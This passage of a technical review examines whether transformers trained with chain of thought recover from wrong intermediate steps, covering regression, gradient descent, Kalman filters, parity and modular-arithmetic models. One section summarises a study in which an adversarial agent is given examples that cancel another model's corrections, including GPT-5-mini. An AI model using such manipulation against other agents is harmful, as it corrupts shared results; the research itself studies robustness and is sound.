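If s is below 2, the formula gives a negative r. For example, with d = 5 and σ² = 0.25, r is −1/3 and the raw inputs get a weight of 4/3. Cui and colleagues' formula therefore contradicts the statement in their preprint that the weight on the estimate is positive for any amount of noise and any d.

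A negative weight makes sense when the readings are clean. In the example with d = 1 and no noise, s is 0 and r is −1. The estimate and the direct prediction are both 1.1, and the answer is 2 × 1.1 − 1.1 × 1.1 = 0.99. Because m overshoots along with ẑ, the negative weight cancels most of the model's error. This is closer to self-correction than anything that happens with a positive weight.

But the same model handles a planted error badly. With r = −1, an error of +0.3 in the estimate changes the answer by about −0.3, which is the full error with its sign reversed. With r = −1/3, it changes the answer by −0.1. A model can thus be good at correcting the errors it normally makes and bad at correcting planted ones, or the other way round, so an experiment with planted errors doesn't measure how well a model corrects its own.

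### Training on correct estimates removes the discount

Cui and colleagues minimise a loss on the final answer, which the model produces using its own estimate ẑ. Training therefore includes the model's estimation errors, which teacher forcing would leave out.

The difference is easy to calculate. If step two always received the true z during training, the loss to order 1/D would be

σ² + (1/D) × [2 + σ² + (1 − r)²(d − 1)(1 + σ²)]

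This is smallest at r = 1. A true z contains information about the query that the examples can't fully supply, so the best model gives z full weight and x none. For d = 5, σ² = 1 and D = 40, the loss during training would be 1.075. In use, the same model would have to work from its own estimates, which would raise its loss to 1.325, the same as for Stepwise ICL. It would also pass on a planted error in full, even though x was in the prompt.

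That fits the filtering that Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues observed, because their training objective gives each step the correct output of the previous one. Looking back at x would not improve the predictions of a model trained this way. At least in the regression task, the model gives its own estimate less weight only when the raw inputs are available and the training includes imperfect estimates.

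Cui and colleagues also trained single-layer transformers on the task for 200,000 steps, using ordinary softmax attention instead of linear attention. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, Coherent CoT reached a lower error than Stepwise ICL, as the theory predicts. However, they adapted the code of Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues and don't say whether step two received true or estimated values during training. They report neither d nor σ², so readers can't calculate the r that the theory would predict. They also didn't plant an error in ẑ, which would have directly measured how much weight the trained model gave it. The simulation supports the claim that keeping x helps, but it doesn't show whether the trained network discounts its estimate.

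### Noise in the examples

To find out which errors do the most harm, Cui and colleagues also add random noise to the x, z or y values of the solved examples in the prompt and calculate how much the loss increases. They conclude that noise in x or z matters but noise in y hardly does, and therefore that chains of thought are more sensitive to errors in intermediate steps than in final answers.

The noise is in the D worked examples, and the model averages over them, so its effect shrinks as D grows. Whether a model recovers from its own wrong step is a different question, because averaging over the examples doesn't reduce noise in the query's own ẑ. If that noise has variance t, it adds about r²t to the loss regardless of D. For r = 1/3 and t = 1, the loss would rise by about 0.111, compared with about 1 for Stepwise ICL.

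The result for y is also wrong for the linear model. Cui and colleagues find that extra noise in the examples' y values costs less than order 1/D, so that it becomes negligible even compared with the other losses. But adding noise to these values is the same as raising σ² in the examples, and their main loss formula already charges for that. With added noise of variance t, the extra cost is

(t/D) × [1 + (d − 1)(1 − r)²]

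The last lines of their proof drop this penalty by replacing several positive terms with a multiple of (a + r − 1)², which is zero at the best weights.

The results for x and z have smaller slips. In both, the preprint prints the last term without its factor of 1/D, though a later proof puts it back. The last term for x also lacks a factor of d. With these repairs, noise in z costs (t/D) × r²(d + 3 + σ²), and noise in each entry of x costs (dt/D) × [1 + (1 − r)²σ²]. For d = 5, D = 40 and t = 1, the increases in the loss are:

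| Noise added to the examples' | σ² = 1 (r = 0.33) | σ² = 2 (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| x values | 0.181 | 0.165 |
| z values | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| y values | 0.069 | 0.041 |

When σ² = 1, noise in the final answers does more harm than noise in the intermediate steps, which reverses the paper's ranking, but the ranking holds when σ² = 2. The reversal happens because a model that gives little weight to z is barely affected by errors in z and relies more on the y values paired with x.

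In their simulation, noise in y left the loss almost unchanged, while noise in x or z raised it a good deal. This agrees with their theorem but not with the repaired formula for σ² = 1. The simulation used softmax attention, so it needn't follow a formula for linear attention. The trained network may also have had an r close to 1, which would mean it hardly discounted its estimates. Noise in y would then raise the loss by only t/D, and noise in z would raise it by several times as much.

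### Prompts that contain wrong solutions

Cui and colleagues used the sensitivity results to suggest a change to chain-of-thought prompts for the language models of the time. For each example question, they added a wrong solution, labelled it as wrong, explained the mistake and then gave the correct solution.

They tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro and DeepSeek 67B on five sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in two and fell slightly in one. In one of the larger gains, Gemini Pro improved from 58.2% to 64.8% on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them. Many of the other gains were below two percentage points.

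The explanations seemed to help. On the swapping task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was 61.2% with them, 57.6% without them, and 56.5% with the ordinary prompt. On questions about dates and about a table of penguins, prompts containing wrong solutions without explanations did slightly worse than prompts with no wrong solutions.

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on mathematics problems. Across seven models and four datasets, showing wrong and correct answers side by side worked better on average without explanations. Llama 3 70B, for example, solved 93.3% of a set of school word problems without explanations, 92.8% with them and 91.8% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and the differences in accuracy are small, so it is unclear what role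 the explanations play.

Neither result tests the regression theory. The wrong steps belong to other questions, and the prompt labels them as wrong. Nobody altered a step in the model's own solution to see whether it would go back to the question. A model may score higher on such prompts because it makes fewer mistakes, not because it recovers from them better, and final accuracy doesn't show which. The prompting method is also mostly of historical interest. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that traditional worked examples had become largely ineffective for the open-source models available at the time.

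### Softmax attention and more steps

Cui and colleagues analyse two steps and linear attention. *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had already covered softmax attention and chains of any fixed length, for a task that requires looking up patterns instead of calculating numbers. Each step turns one pattern into another, and the examples in the prompt show which pattern leads to which.

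They prove that a one-layer transformer learns to filter its examples during training. At step k, it puts nearly all its attention on step k of the examples whose input matches the pattern it has just written. It then outputs the pattern that most often comes next in these examples. In their experiments, the share of attention on the matching examples rose to about 1 during training.

Such a model does not give its own earlier output less weight. If it wrote the wrong pattern at one step, it would look up what follows that pattern and continue from there. The original query would still be in the prompt, but the model would barely attend to it. As in the regression task with true z values, the training prompts contain only correct earlier steps.

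Li, Lu and colleagues prove that the model can tolerate wrong steps in the prompt's examples if there are enough examples and the correct continuation is the most common one at every step. In one of their illustrations, the examples make the correct transition 60% of the time at both steps, yet 56% of them end with the wrong final pattern, because some errors lead to the same wrong ending. A model can still get the right answer by taking the most common continuation at each step, whereas copying the most common final pattern would give the wrong one. This majority vote protects the model against bad examples, but the proof assumes that the query's own chain has been correct so far, so it doesn't cover recovery from a wrong step in that chain.

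*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* and *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (both Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) extend regression to longer chains. They study refinement in models that estimate β itself and compare the estimate with the examples at every step.

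## Gradient descent written out as a chain of thought

Two-step regression only discounts a planted error, but refinement can keep shrinking it. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a transformer that refines its estimate by writing out gradient descent one step at a time. The experiments don't include planted errors, but the model is simple enough that we can calculate what would happen to one.

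### The task and the model

Each prompt contains n examples, each pairing a list x of d random numbers with a noiseless value y = w*ᵀx. The d hidden weights in w* change from prompt to prompt, as β did in two-step regression, but here the model has to output w* itself.

The prompt is a table where each token is a column of 2d + 2 numbers, with slots for x, y, an estimate of the weights and a marker. A column for an example contains x and y, with zeros in the other slots. A column for an estimate contains the estimate and a marker of 1, with zeros in the x and y slots. The chain starts from w₀ = 0, and the model adds each new estimate as another column.

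The model is one layer of linear attention. In the solution that Huang and colleagues construct, the latest estimate w gives example j an attention score of x_jᵀw − y_j, which is the error that w makes on that example. The layer multiplies each x_j by its score, averages the results, multiplies the average by −η and adds it to w:

w_i = w_{i−1} − ηX(Xᵀw_{i−1} − yᵀ)/n

The columns of X are the examples' x lists, y is the row of their y values, and η is the step size. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error.

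Without a chain, the layer runs once. Huang and colleagues prove that it then can't do better than a single gradient step from zero, with η = n/(n + d + 1). The loss is half the expected squared distance from w*. For d = 10 and n = 20, their formula gives a loss of 1.77, compared with 5 for a model that always answers zero.

With a chain of thought, the same layer takes one gradient descent step for each estimate it writes, and the number of steps it needs grows only with the logarithm of d. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, η is 0.5 and the examples are plentiful. Each step then roughly halves the distance to w*, so ten steps reduce the expected squared distance from about 1,000 to about 0.001.

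### What happens to a wrong estimate

Because the data have no noise, yᵀ = Xᵀw*. Substituting this into the update and subtracting w* from both sides gives

w_i − w* = (I − ηXXᵀ/n)(w_{i−1} − w*)

The matrix S = XXᵀ/n has d perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how much the examples vary along it. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ.

Take a single weight with a true value of 3 and two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = −1 with y = −3. The average of x² is 1, so λ = 1. Let η be 0.5, and suppose an experimenter writes 11 as the current estimate:

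| Step | Estimate | Errors on the two examples | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 11 | +8, −8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | +4, −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | +2, −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | +1, −1 | 1 |

The model can recover without a separate error detector because it already measures how badly the estimate fits the examples at every step, and a worse fit leads to a larger correction. A planted error of 800 would also halve each time. The chain can be far from the right answer when the error arrives, because the update is linear in the estimate, so the gap between a chain with the planted error and the same chain without it shrinks by the same factors.

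The correction can only come from the raw examples. Earlier estimates have zeros in their x and y slots, so they get a score of zero and contribute nothing. There is only one layer, so no earlier layer's results could preserve the right value either. Masking the two examples after planting the 11 would make the layer add nothing to the estimate and write 11 at every later step. Changing the examples' y values to 5 and −5 instead would make the chain approach 5.

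The model's own prediction errors fade in the same way. Huang and colleagues note that small errors could accumulate or even grow exponentially once the model works from its own outputs. To rule this out, they write the final error as a sum with one term for each step's prediction error. Each later step multiplies that term by roughly I − ηS. As long as this factor shrinks errors in every direction, the total levels off, as in the general bounds.

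### Learning the rule from correct chains

Huang and colleagues train the model by teacher forcing on correct gradient-descent chains, with w* as the target after the last estimate, so the model gets no training in recovering from a wrong estimate.

In two-step regression, such training removed any reason to look back at x. In gradient descent, a correct estimate usually isn't enough to determine the next one, so training rewards a model for rereading the examples.

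Correct chains don't fully determine which rule a model will learn. With very many examples, S is close to the identity matrix, and for η = 0.5 the correct chain is nearly 0.5w*, 0.75w*, 0.875w* and so on. After the first two estimates, a model could continue this chain by adding half of the latest change each time, without using the examples. A planted error of 8 would then grow to 12, 14 and 15, approaching 16.

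Huang and colleagues prove that their model instead learns the gradient rule under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small updates. The proof assumes that the irrelevant weights start at zero, one weight stays fixed, and n is larger than d by a factor of about (log d)⁵. The training loss then falls below any target ε in a time proportional to log d + log(1/ε), provided ε is above a limit that shrinks as a power of 1/d.

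Their experiments needed fewer assumptions. They used d = 10, n = 20 and η = 0.4, started from random weights and trained for 750 rounds of 1,000 prompts. The trained weights were close to zero except in the entries that the gradient rule uses. The evaluation loss, measured on chains of the model's own estimates, was near zero with 10 steps and even lower with 20, 30 and 40.

These weights are better evidence about planted errors than the low loss is, since a model that extrapolated could also do well on undisturbed chains. With η = 0.4, a planted error of 8 along a direction with eigenvalue λ = 1 would shrink to 4.8, 2.9 and 1.7 over the next three steps. In large problems with two examples per weight, the eigenvalues of S range from about 0.09 to 2.9. An error along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue takes about 20 steps to halve, while one step cuts an error along the direction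 with the largest to a sixth and reverses its sign.

A model can learn the gradient rule even when its training includes no chains. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) trained the same kind of layer to predict w* in one step from w₀ = 0 and let it write a chain only after training. The layer then refined its estimates by a rule close to Newton's method, which adapts the step size to each direction.

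But the part of the layer that reads the current estimate had no effect during this training, because that estimate was always zero. It kept the initial value that Javanmard and colleagues had given it, which happens to be the right one for refinement. If that part had started at zero, the model would have learned the same one-step answer, but in a chain it would have added the same step repeatedly, and a planted 8 would have stayed 8.

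### When the error does not fade

Each step multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so errors in all directions shrink only if the step size η is below 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue. The trained model can't adjust η because it is stored in the weights. Suppose η = 0.5 and a new prompt has x values twice as large as in training. The eigenvalue rises from 1 to 4, the factor becomes −1, and the error alternates between 8 and −8 indefinitely. If the x values are three times as large, the factor is −3.5 and the error grows from 8 to −28 and then 98.

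Huang and colleagues' generalisation theorem has the same limit. It covers prompts whose x values have a different covariance from the training data, provided that all eigenvalues of the new covariance lie between δ/η and (2 − δ)/η for some positive constant δ. Every step then multiplies an error by at most about 1 − δ. For η = 0.4 and δ = 0.2, the eigenvalues may range from 0.5 to 4.5. The theorem also allows the model to write more steps than it did in training. When they tried ten such covariances, the loss again came close to zero.

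Javanmard and colleagues found that extra steps can make the estimate worse when the training data contained too little of what a test prompt requires. This happens because their update rule takes large steps in directions along which the training examples varied little. If the inputs' average squared value along one direction was 0.2 in training and is 1 in the prompt, a step multiplies the error in that direction by about 1 − 1/0.2 = −4, so an error of 8 becomes −32.

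The examples also have to cover every direction. With fewer examples than weights, S has at least one eigenvalue of zero, and an error in the corresponding direction never shrinks. For example, if there are two weights and every x is (1, 0), a planted error of 8 in the second weight doesn't affect any prediction, so the model can't detect it from the examples. As Javanmard and colleagues note, such an error is harmless if later queries also avoid that direction. It does matter if the model has to output the weights themselves.

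With noisy labels, the chain would return to the best fit rather than the true weight. Huang and colleagues' data have no noise, but with noise the same update would still stop where X(Xᵀw − yᵀ) = 0, which is the least-squares solution. Suppose the true weight is 3 and the two labels are 3.4 and −3.0. The best fit is then 3.2, so a planted estimate of 11 moves towards 3.2, and so does a planted estimate of 3, even though 3 is correct. As in two-step regression, going back to the examples can't correct an error that came from the examples.

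An error also takes later steps to shrink. In Huang and colleagues' setup, the model reads its last written estimate once more to produce the answer, so it can still correct an error in that estimate once, but it has no step left to correct an error in the answer itself.

### Momentum and the use of older estimates

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, added a second stage of training in which the model works from its own estimates and the target at every step is w*. They also marked each estimate with its position in the chain. After this training, the model's estimates closely matched those of the Heavy-Ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous change to each gradient descent step and is faster than gradient descent alone.

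The experiments used 16 weights with 32 examples, and 12 weights with 24 examples, over 24 steps. Models without the position markers, or with only the first stage of training, did no better than gradient descent. Training a randomly initialized model with only the second stage was unstable and failed.

Heavy-Ball responds to a planted error differently from gradient descent because its momentum term counts the sudden jump as a previous step and pushes the estimate further in the same direction. With λ = 1, a step size of 0.5 and a momentum of 0.25, an error of 8 becomes 6, 2.5 and 0.375 over the next three steps. Under gradient descent it would become 4, 2 and 1, so Heavy-Ball's error shrinks more slowly at first and then faster.

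That calculation is for the textbook method, and the transformer might react differently to a planted error. Cai and Cao prove that, without such an error, the transformer's estimates come close to Heavy-Ball's in the second half of the chain, one step behind. But the transformer computes its estimates differently, using learned weights to combine all its earlier ones, and two procedures that produce the same undisturbed chain can still respond differently to an error. Cai and Cao's experiments don't include a planted error.

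### Continuing from another model's estimate

The experiment closest to a planted error comes from Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives*. They trained single-layer models on correct gradient-descent chains, much as Huang and colleagues did, then gave two such models separate sets of examples and let each continue from the other's latest estimate.

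The shared estimate approached the weights implied by the two sets when those weights were nearly the same, but both models had a lasting error when they differed. For a single weight, suppose one model's examples imply 3, the other's imply 11, and both sets have the same eigenvalue. With very small steps, the estimate settles near 7.

Neither case shows how a model recovers from one bad estimate. In the first, the other model's estimates were moving towards the right answer anyway. In the second, the other model reintroduced the error at every turn. If an experimenter adds 8 to the error before every step and each step halves it, the error after each step will stay at about 8. A single planted error could therefore still fade, despite the lasting error in the second case.

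Cosentino and colleagues also designed an attack in which one model is given examples that make it cancel the other's corrections. The attacking model reached its own target, while the other stayed away from the right weights. The same happened with GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI. Its prompt included the earlier estimates, partly so that it could filter out the attack. But the prompt also supplied the gradient formula and asked only for the gradient at the current estimate, and a program then used that gradient to update the estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5-mini would reject a bad estimate if it could choose its own method.

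### Kalman filters

In gradient descent, the model reads the same examples at every step. A Kalman filter receives a new observation each time. It estimates a hidden state that changes over time, such as the position of a moving object, from noisy measurements. If the state changes by a matrix A at each step and the measurements are y = Cx + noise, the filter computes

x̂_t = Ax̂_{t−1} + L(y_{t−1} − Cx̂_{t−1})

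A Luenberger observer predicts the next state from its last estimate, then corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual measurement and the one that estimate implied. The gain matrix L sets the size of the correction. If A maps each state to the next and C maps a state to its measurement, each step multiplies the estimate's error by A − LC. With A = C = 1 and L = 0.5, an error of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1.

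In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) construct a one-layer softmax transformer that approximates a Kalman filter. Its inputs are its own last H state estimates and the matching observations. It computes a candidate for the new state from each pair, then averages the candidates, giving the most weight to those closest to the newest candidate. The average differs slightly from the Kalman filter's update, so every step introduces a small error.

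Goel and Bartlett prove that those errors stay bounded. For any ε above zero, a sharp enough attention pattern keeps the transformer's estimates within ε of the Kalman filter's at all times. The proof relies on A − LC being stable, which means that multiplying any error by it repeatedly shrinks the error toward zero. They also assume that the observations eventually reveal every part of the state, much as the regression examples have to cover every direction.

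The theorem's proof extends to planted errors, although the theorem doesn't mention them. The limit on each step's new error holds whatever the earlier estimates were, so a planted error fades at the rate set by A − LC until only the allowed error of ε remains. It may grow for a few steps first if A − LC mixes the parts of the state. New observations also help correct errors caused by noise, because a misleading early measurement loses influence as later ones arrive. Gradient descent on a fixed set of noisy examples instead keeps returning to the same wrong fit.

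Goel and Bartlett choose the transformer's weights by hand and leave open whether training would produce them. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on simulated systems of this kind. With enough layers and a long enough context, the models' predictions of the next measurement closely matched the Kalman filter's. Small models with short contexts behaved more like ordinary regression methods.

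Akram and Vikalo's models take as input the raw measurements and a description of the system, but not their own earlier state estimates. Any such estimate exists only in the model's internal states, so an experimenter has no written value to replace. The results show that training can produce accurate filtering, but not whether a trained filter would recover from a wrong estimate in its own chain of thought.

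## Parity and modular arithmetic: exact values, where recovery has to be trained

Gradient descent can improve a regression estimate step by step because the estimate can be nearly right. In exact arithmetic, being close to the right value often doesn't help. In arithmetic modulo 23, for example, every result is the remainder after division by 23, so the possible values are 0 to 22, and 22 + 1 = 0. Suppose a chain contains an 8 that should be a 7, and the next step multiplies it by 12. The correct product is 84, which has remainder 15, but the chain gets 96, which has remainder 4.

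Discounting a wrong value doesn't work either. In arithmetic modulo 23, the values 22 and 0 are neighbours, but their average is 11, which is as far from both as possible. Errors also don't fade in later steps, because adding a correct number to a wrong value always gives another wrong value and, since 23 is prime, so does multiplying it by any correct number except 0. To repair the error, a model has to compute the value again.

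Parity is the simplest task of this kind. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Flipping any one bit, or any one intermediate product, flips the answer.

### A tree of two-bit products

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies how a transformer learns parity. Each input has d bits, and the answer is the product of k of them. Those k positions are the same for every input, but the model must learn them from the training data.

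Their chain of thought multiplies two values at a time. For k = 8, the first level multiplies the input bits in pairs to get four products, the second multiplies those in pairs to get two, and the third multiplies those two to get the answer. In general, there are k − 1 products on log₂ k levels.

The model has one attention layer, and its attention weights depend only on position. After training, each step puts half its attention on each of the two values it multiplies, so it computes their average, which is 1, 0 or −1. A fixed function φ then turns the average into the product, with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1.

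This function removes small errors but preserves large ones. With the φ that Kim and Suzuki used in their experiments, if one of the two values is off by e and e is below 1, the product is off by e², so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25 after one step and about 0.06 after two. If e is above 1, the product is off by 2 − (2 − e)², so an error of 1.5 becomes 1.75 and then 1.94, approaching 2, which is a completely flipped bit. Once a bit has flipped, later steps pass the error on in full.

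### Learning with and without correct earlier steps

Under teacher forcing, the product of only one pair of earlier values matches a step's target on every training example, while the product of any other pair matches about half the time. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with somewhat more than d² examples, this difference is enough for the model to learn all the steps in one gradient update.

Without teacher forcing, the model has to work from its own intermediate values. At first it attends equally to all the bits it can see. Their average is close to 0, so φ returns about −1 whatever the input. The second level therefore has to learn from first-level products that are always about −1. Kim and Suzuki explain that such errors grow exponentially from level to level and outweigh the useful part of the gradient.

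Their solution is to keep each level out of the training until the level below it works:

1. They add random bit strings to the data. These have no labels, but the model computes intermediate products for them in the same way as for the training examples.
2. Before a level produces its output, a filter checks the level below. A product of random bits should be +1 about half the time. If some step gives almost exactly −1 on all the extra strings, it hasn't learned anything yet.
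3. In that case, the filter sets the output of the level above to zero. A zeroed output contributes no gradient, so the useless values can't mislead the steps that build on them.
4. The first level reads the raw bits, so it can learn straight away. Its products then start to vary across the extra strings, which switches off the filter for the second level. Once the second level has learned its products, the third can start.

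Kim and Suzuki prove that one gradient update per level is enough, so parity over eight bits takes three updates. They also let each step read only from lower levels, which means an error can pass through at most log₂ k levels instead of k − 1 steps.

In their experiments, the inputs had 64 bits, and k was 8, 16 or 32. A plain chain, with neither teacher forcing nor the filter, solved the task for k = 8 but not for 16 or 32. For k = 32, its final answers never became better than guessing. Models with teacher forcing or with the filter learned the task for all three values of k.

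The filter is still formally part of the model at inference, but it no longer has any effect because every level has learned to produce varied outputs. It couldn't catch a wrong bit in a particular chain, because it tests whether a step's output varies across many strings. A step that had learned to multiply the wrong two bits would also pass. The version in the experiments checks whether any attention weight has risen above 0.4, without using the intermediate values.

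### Recovery without a memory of the old value

The trained parity model could still recover from a planted error, independently of the filter, because Kim and Suzuki run the same layer repeatedly over the whole sequence, and each run recalculates every product from the two values below it. They left out the skip connection, which usually carries a position's old state forward, so the model can't keep an old product even if it is right.

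Suppose an experimenter flips a first-level product after the model has finished an eight-bit problem and then runs the layer again. The first run restores that product from the raw bits but calculates the second-level product from the flipped value. The second run corrects the second-level product but calculates the answer from its earlier, wrong value. The third run corrects the answer, leaving no errors.

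Kim and Suzuki didn't test what happens when an intermediate product is flipped, but their equations imply that the model would correct it from the raw inputs. In an ordinary chain of thought, where the model writes each product once and moves on, the same flip would reach the answer. A model with skip connections can also learn to keep a value once it has calculated it.

### A looped model for modular arithmetic

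In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a looped transformer that can keep its old values and has to solve systems of equations modulo 23. In one example, x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, so x₂₃ = 22. The equations form a graph in which each variable depends on its parents, and the parents of x₂₃ are x₇ and x₄₂.

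The training graphs had up to 32 variables, and the test graphs had up to 128. A graph counts as solved only if every value is right, so a model with an independent error rate of 0.1% per variable would solve 97% of graphs with 32 variables but only 88% of those with 128.

The model runs one block of transformer layers repeatedly over all the equations at once. Every token has a state with four fields: the kind of symbol, the variable's name, the operation and the value. A variable's value starts empty. The first pass fills in the variables that an equation sets to a number, and each later pass fills in variables one layer deeper in the graph, so deeper graphs need more passes. After every pass, the training loss covers all the variables that should have been filled in by then, including those from earlier passes.

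Between passes, the model keeps only the most likely entry in each field of its state. Altabaa and colleagues introduced this step, which they call discretisation, to stop small errors from building up over many passes. Like φ in the parity model, it also turns any error large enough to change the most likely entry into a fully wrong value. For example, a state that slightly favours 8 over the correct 7 becomes a plain 8, with no trace of the 7.

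The equations stay available because the names and operations remain in the states from pass to pass. Other looped networks instead feed in the raw inputs on every pass.

### How the model finds the parents' values

To see how the model solves an equation, Altabaa and colleagues examined a version with two layers per block that they had trained without corrupted values. They added an equation with three parents to the end of a 128-variable problem, replaced one parent at a time with another variable, and recorded which attention heads (the attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel) responded. They then kept the same parents but changed their values by editing earlier equations.

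At the position where the result belongs, the model works in three stages:

- In the first layer, separate groups of heads copy the names of the three parents. Heads 4 and 8, for example, copy the first parent's name.
- In the second layer, other groups use these names to find the equations that define the parents, and copy their values.
- A feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, adds the values modulo 23. It uses wave-like functions of the sum that repeat every 23, so that 7 + 15 + 3 = 25 gives the same result as 2.

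This procedure does not depend on the length of the problem, which helps explain why the model can handle graphs much larger than those it was trained on. The procedure could also repair errors if the model repeated it on every pass.

Altabaa and colleagues concluded that their model "does not perform self-correction", because its first-layer heads no longer concentrated on a variable's parents in passes after the one that first gave the variable its value. The model appears to carry the old value forward through the skip connection. This evidence is indirect, since they observed attention patterns and didn't plant an error, but discretisation makes the evidence stronger. The copied names don't survive from one pass to the next, so a model that stops looking up the parents can't retrieve their values.

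As in two-step regression with true z values, training only on correct values did not require the model to go back to the original inputs. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, may have favoured copying.

### Training on corrupted values

To make copying unreliable, Altabaa and colleagues trained other models and, with a small probability on each pass, corrupted a random selection of the stored values. They still trained these models to produce the right values after the next pass. A model that copied its old values would repeat the corrupted ones, whereas a model that recalculated them could recover.

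Consider a graph with three variables: a = 7, b = a + a and c = a × b. The correct values are 7, 14 and 6, because 7 × 14 = 98 leaves 6. Suppose that someone changes b to 9 after the second pass, just before the model calculates c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 2, with b corrupted | 7 | 9 | empty |
| Pass 3, if the model recalculates | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| Pass 4, if the model recalculates | 7 | 14 | 6 |
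| Pass 3, if the model copies old values | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| Pass 4, if the model copies old values | 7 | 9 | 17 |

The third pass restores b to 14 because it calculates b as a + a, without using the old b. But c still comes out as 17, since the model calculates it at the same time from the corrupted b, 9. The fourth pass recalculates c from the restored b. Extra passes repair earlier mistakes this way, but an error in the last pass stays uncorrected.

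The same argument works for any graph. The first pass restores the variables that an equation sets to a number, the second restores those that depend only on them, and so on. If the equations are intact and the model calculates correctly, it recovers every value in a graph with D layers within D passes, even if all the stored values were wrong. Recalculation leaves only the correct solution unchanged, whereas copying preserves any set of values, including wrong ones.

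As with the misread pens, recalculation can't correct an error in the question. If the first equation were a = 8, recalculation would give 8, 16 and 13.

### What the corruption training achieved

The best chain-of-thought models were nearly perfect on graphs with up to 32 variables and still did well at about 40, but their accuracy fell quickly on larger ones. The looped model with continuous states did better, though its accuracy fell slowly as the graphs grew. Discretisation improved it considerably, and adding corruption training let it solve nearly all the graphs at every size up to 128 variables.

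The comparison with chain of thought is weak evidence about error correction. Those models wrote out each equation before solving it, as in "x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁ = 22 × 8 = 15". If such a model has already written 21 for x₂₃, it will probably calculate 21 × 8 and get 7. The definition of x₂₃ is still in the prompt, but the format has no step for recalculating it. Altabaa and colleagues also trained the chain-of-thought models only on correct chains. The looped models differed from them in several ways besides corruption, so it is fairer to compare discrete looped models with and without corruption.

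In that comparison, corruption training made no significant difference with a two-layer block but gave nearly perfect results with a four-layer block. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that a block needs extra layers to correct old errors before it calculates new values. In the three-variable graph, a two-layer block uses one layer to find the parents' names and the other to fetch their values, so it can solve only one equation in sequence per pass. To get c right on the third pass, it would have to restore b first and then use the new b, which should take about twice as many layers. This doesn't fully explain the result, since a two-layer block could still have learned to repair c one pass later.

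Corruption training also wasn't necessary for high accuracy. The best of several two-layer models trained without it solved 99.98% of the larger test graphs, and a model that rarely makes mistakes has few to correct. The results also don't directly measure recovery, because Altabaa and colleagues report how many graphs the models solved, not how often they corrected a corrupted value.

They also don't show where a restored value came from. The loss penalises a wrong value wherever a variable appears, so b is stored both in its own equation and in the equation for c. If the corruption affects only one copy, the model could take the value from the other instead of calculating it from a. An experimenter could rule this out by corrupting every copy of b at once. Discretisation rules out the other alternative, that the corrupted position keeps a hidden trace of the old value.

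### Random errors and the model's own errors

When a value is corrupted at random, the model can usually calculate it correctly, so a second attempt will fix it. But if the model makes an error because it is bad at a particular sum, it may make the same error every time.

Altabaa and colleagues traced the errors of their two-layer model without corruption training on about 23,000 problems with 128 variables. They found 40:

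| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| The first layer looked at the wrong position | 9 |
| The second layer fetched the wrong value | 1 |
| The feedforward network miscalculated | 30 |

In three quarters of the cases, the model had found the right parents and fetched the right values but got the sum wrong. Going back to the equations wouldn't help much with such errors. If the model calculates 7 + 15 + 3 as 3 instead of 2, the same weights will give 3 again from the same inputs, so the wrong value is also a fixed point. This needn't happen every time, because other parts of the state may have changed between passes, and a four-layer model may calculate the sum differently. Random corruption doesn't test whether the model repeats its own errors.

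Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested self-correction in small language models that write out their steps. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training chains, they inserted artificial errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

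Wu and colleagues then gave the models chains that stopped right after an error. Some errors were artificial, and others were natural, made by versions of the same models trained only on correct chains. On Sudoku, a model from the Qwen2.5 family recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step.

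Wu and colleagues designed the artificial errors to resemble the mistakes that such models make. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, they generated 10,000 artificial ones at the same step, and at least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched one of these. So the models failed even though their training had included the kinds of errors they naturally make.

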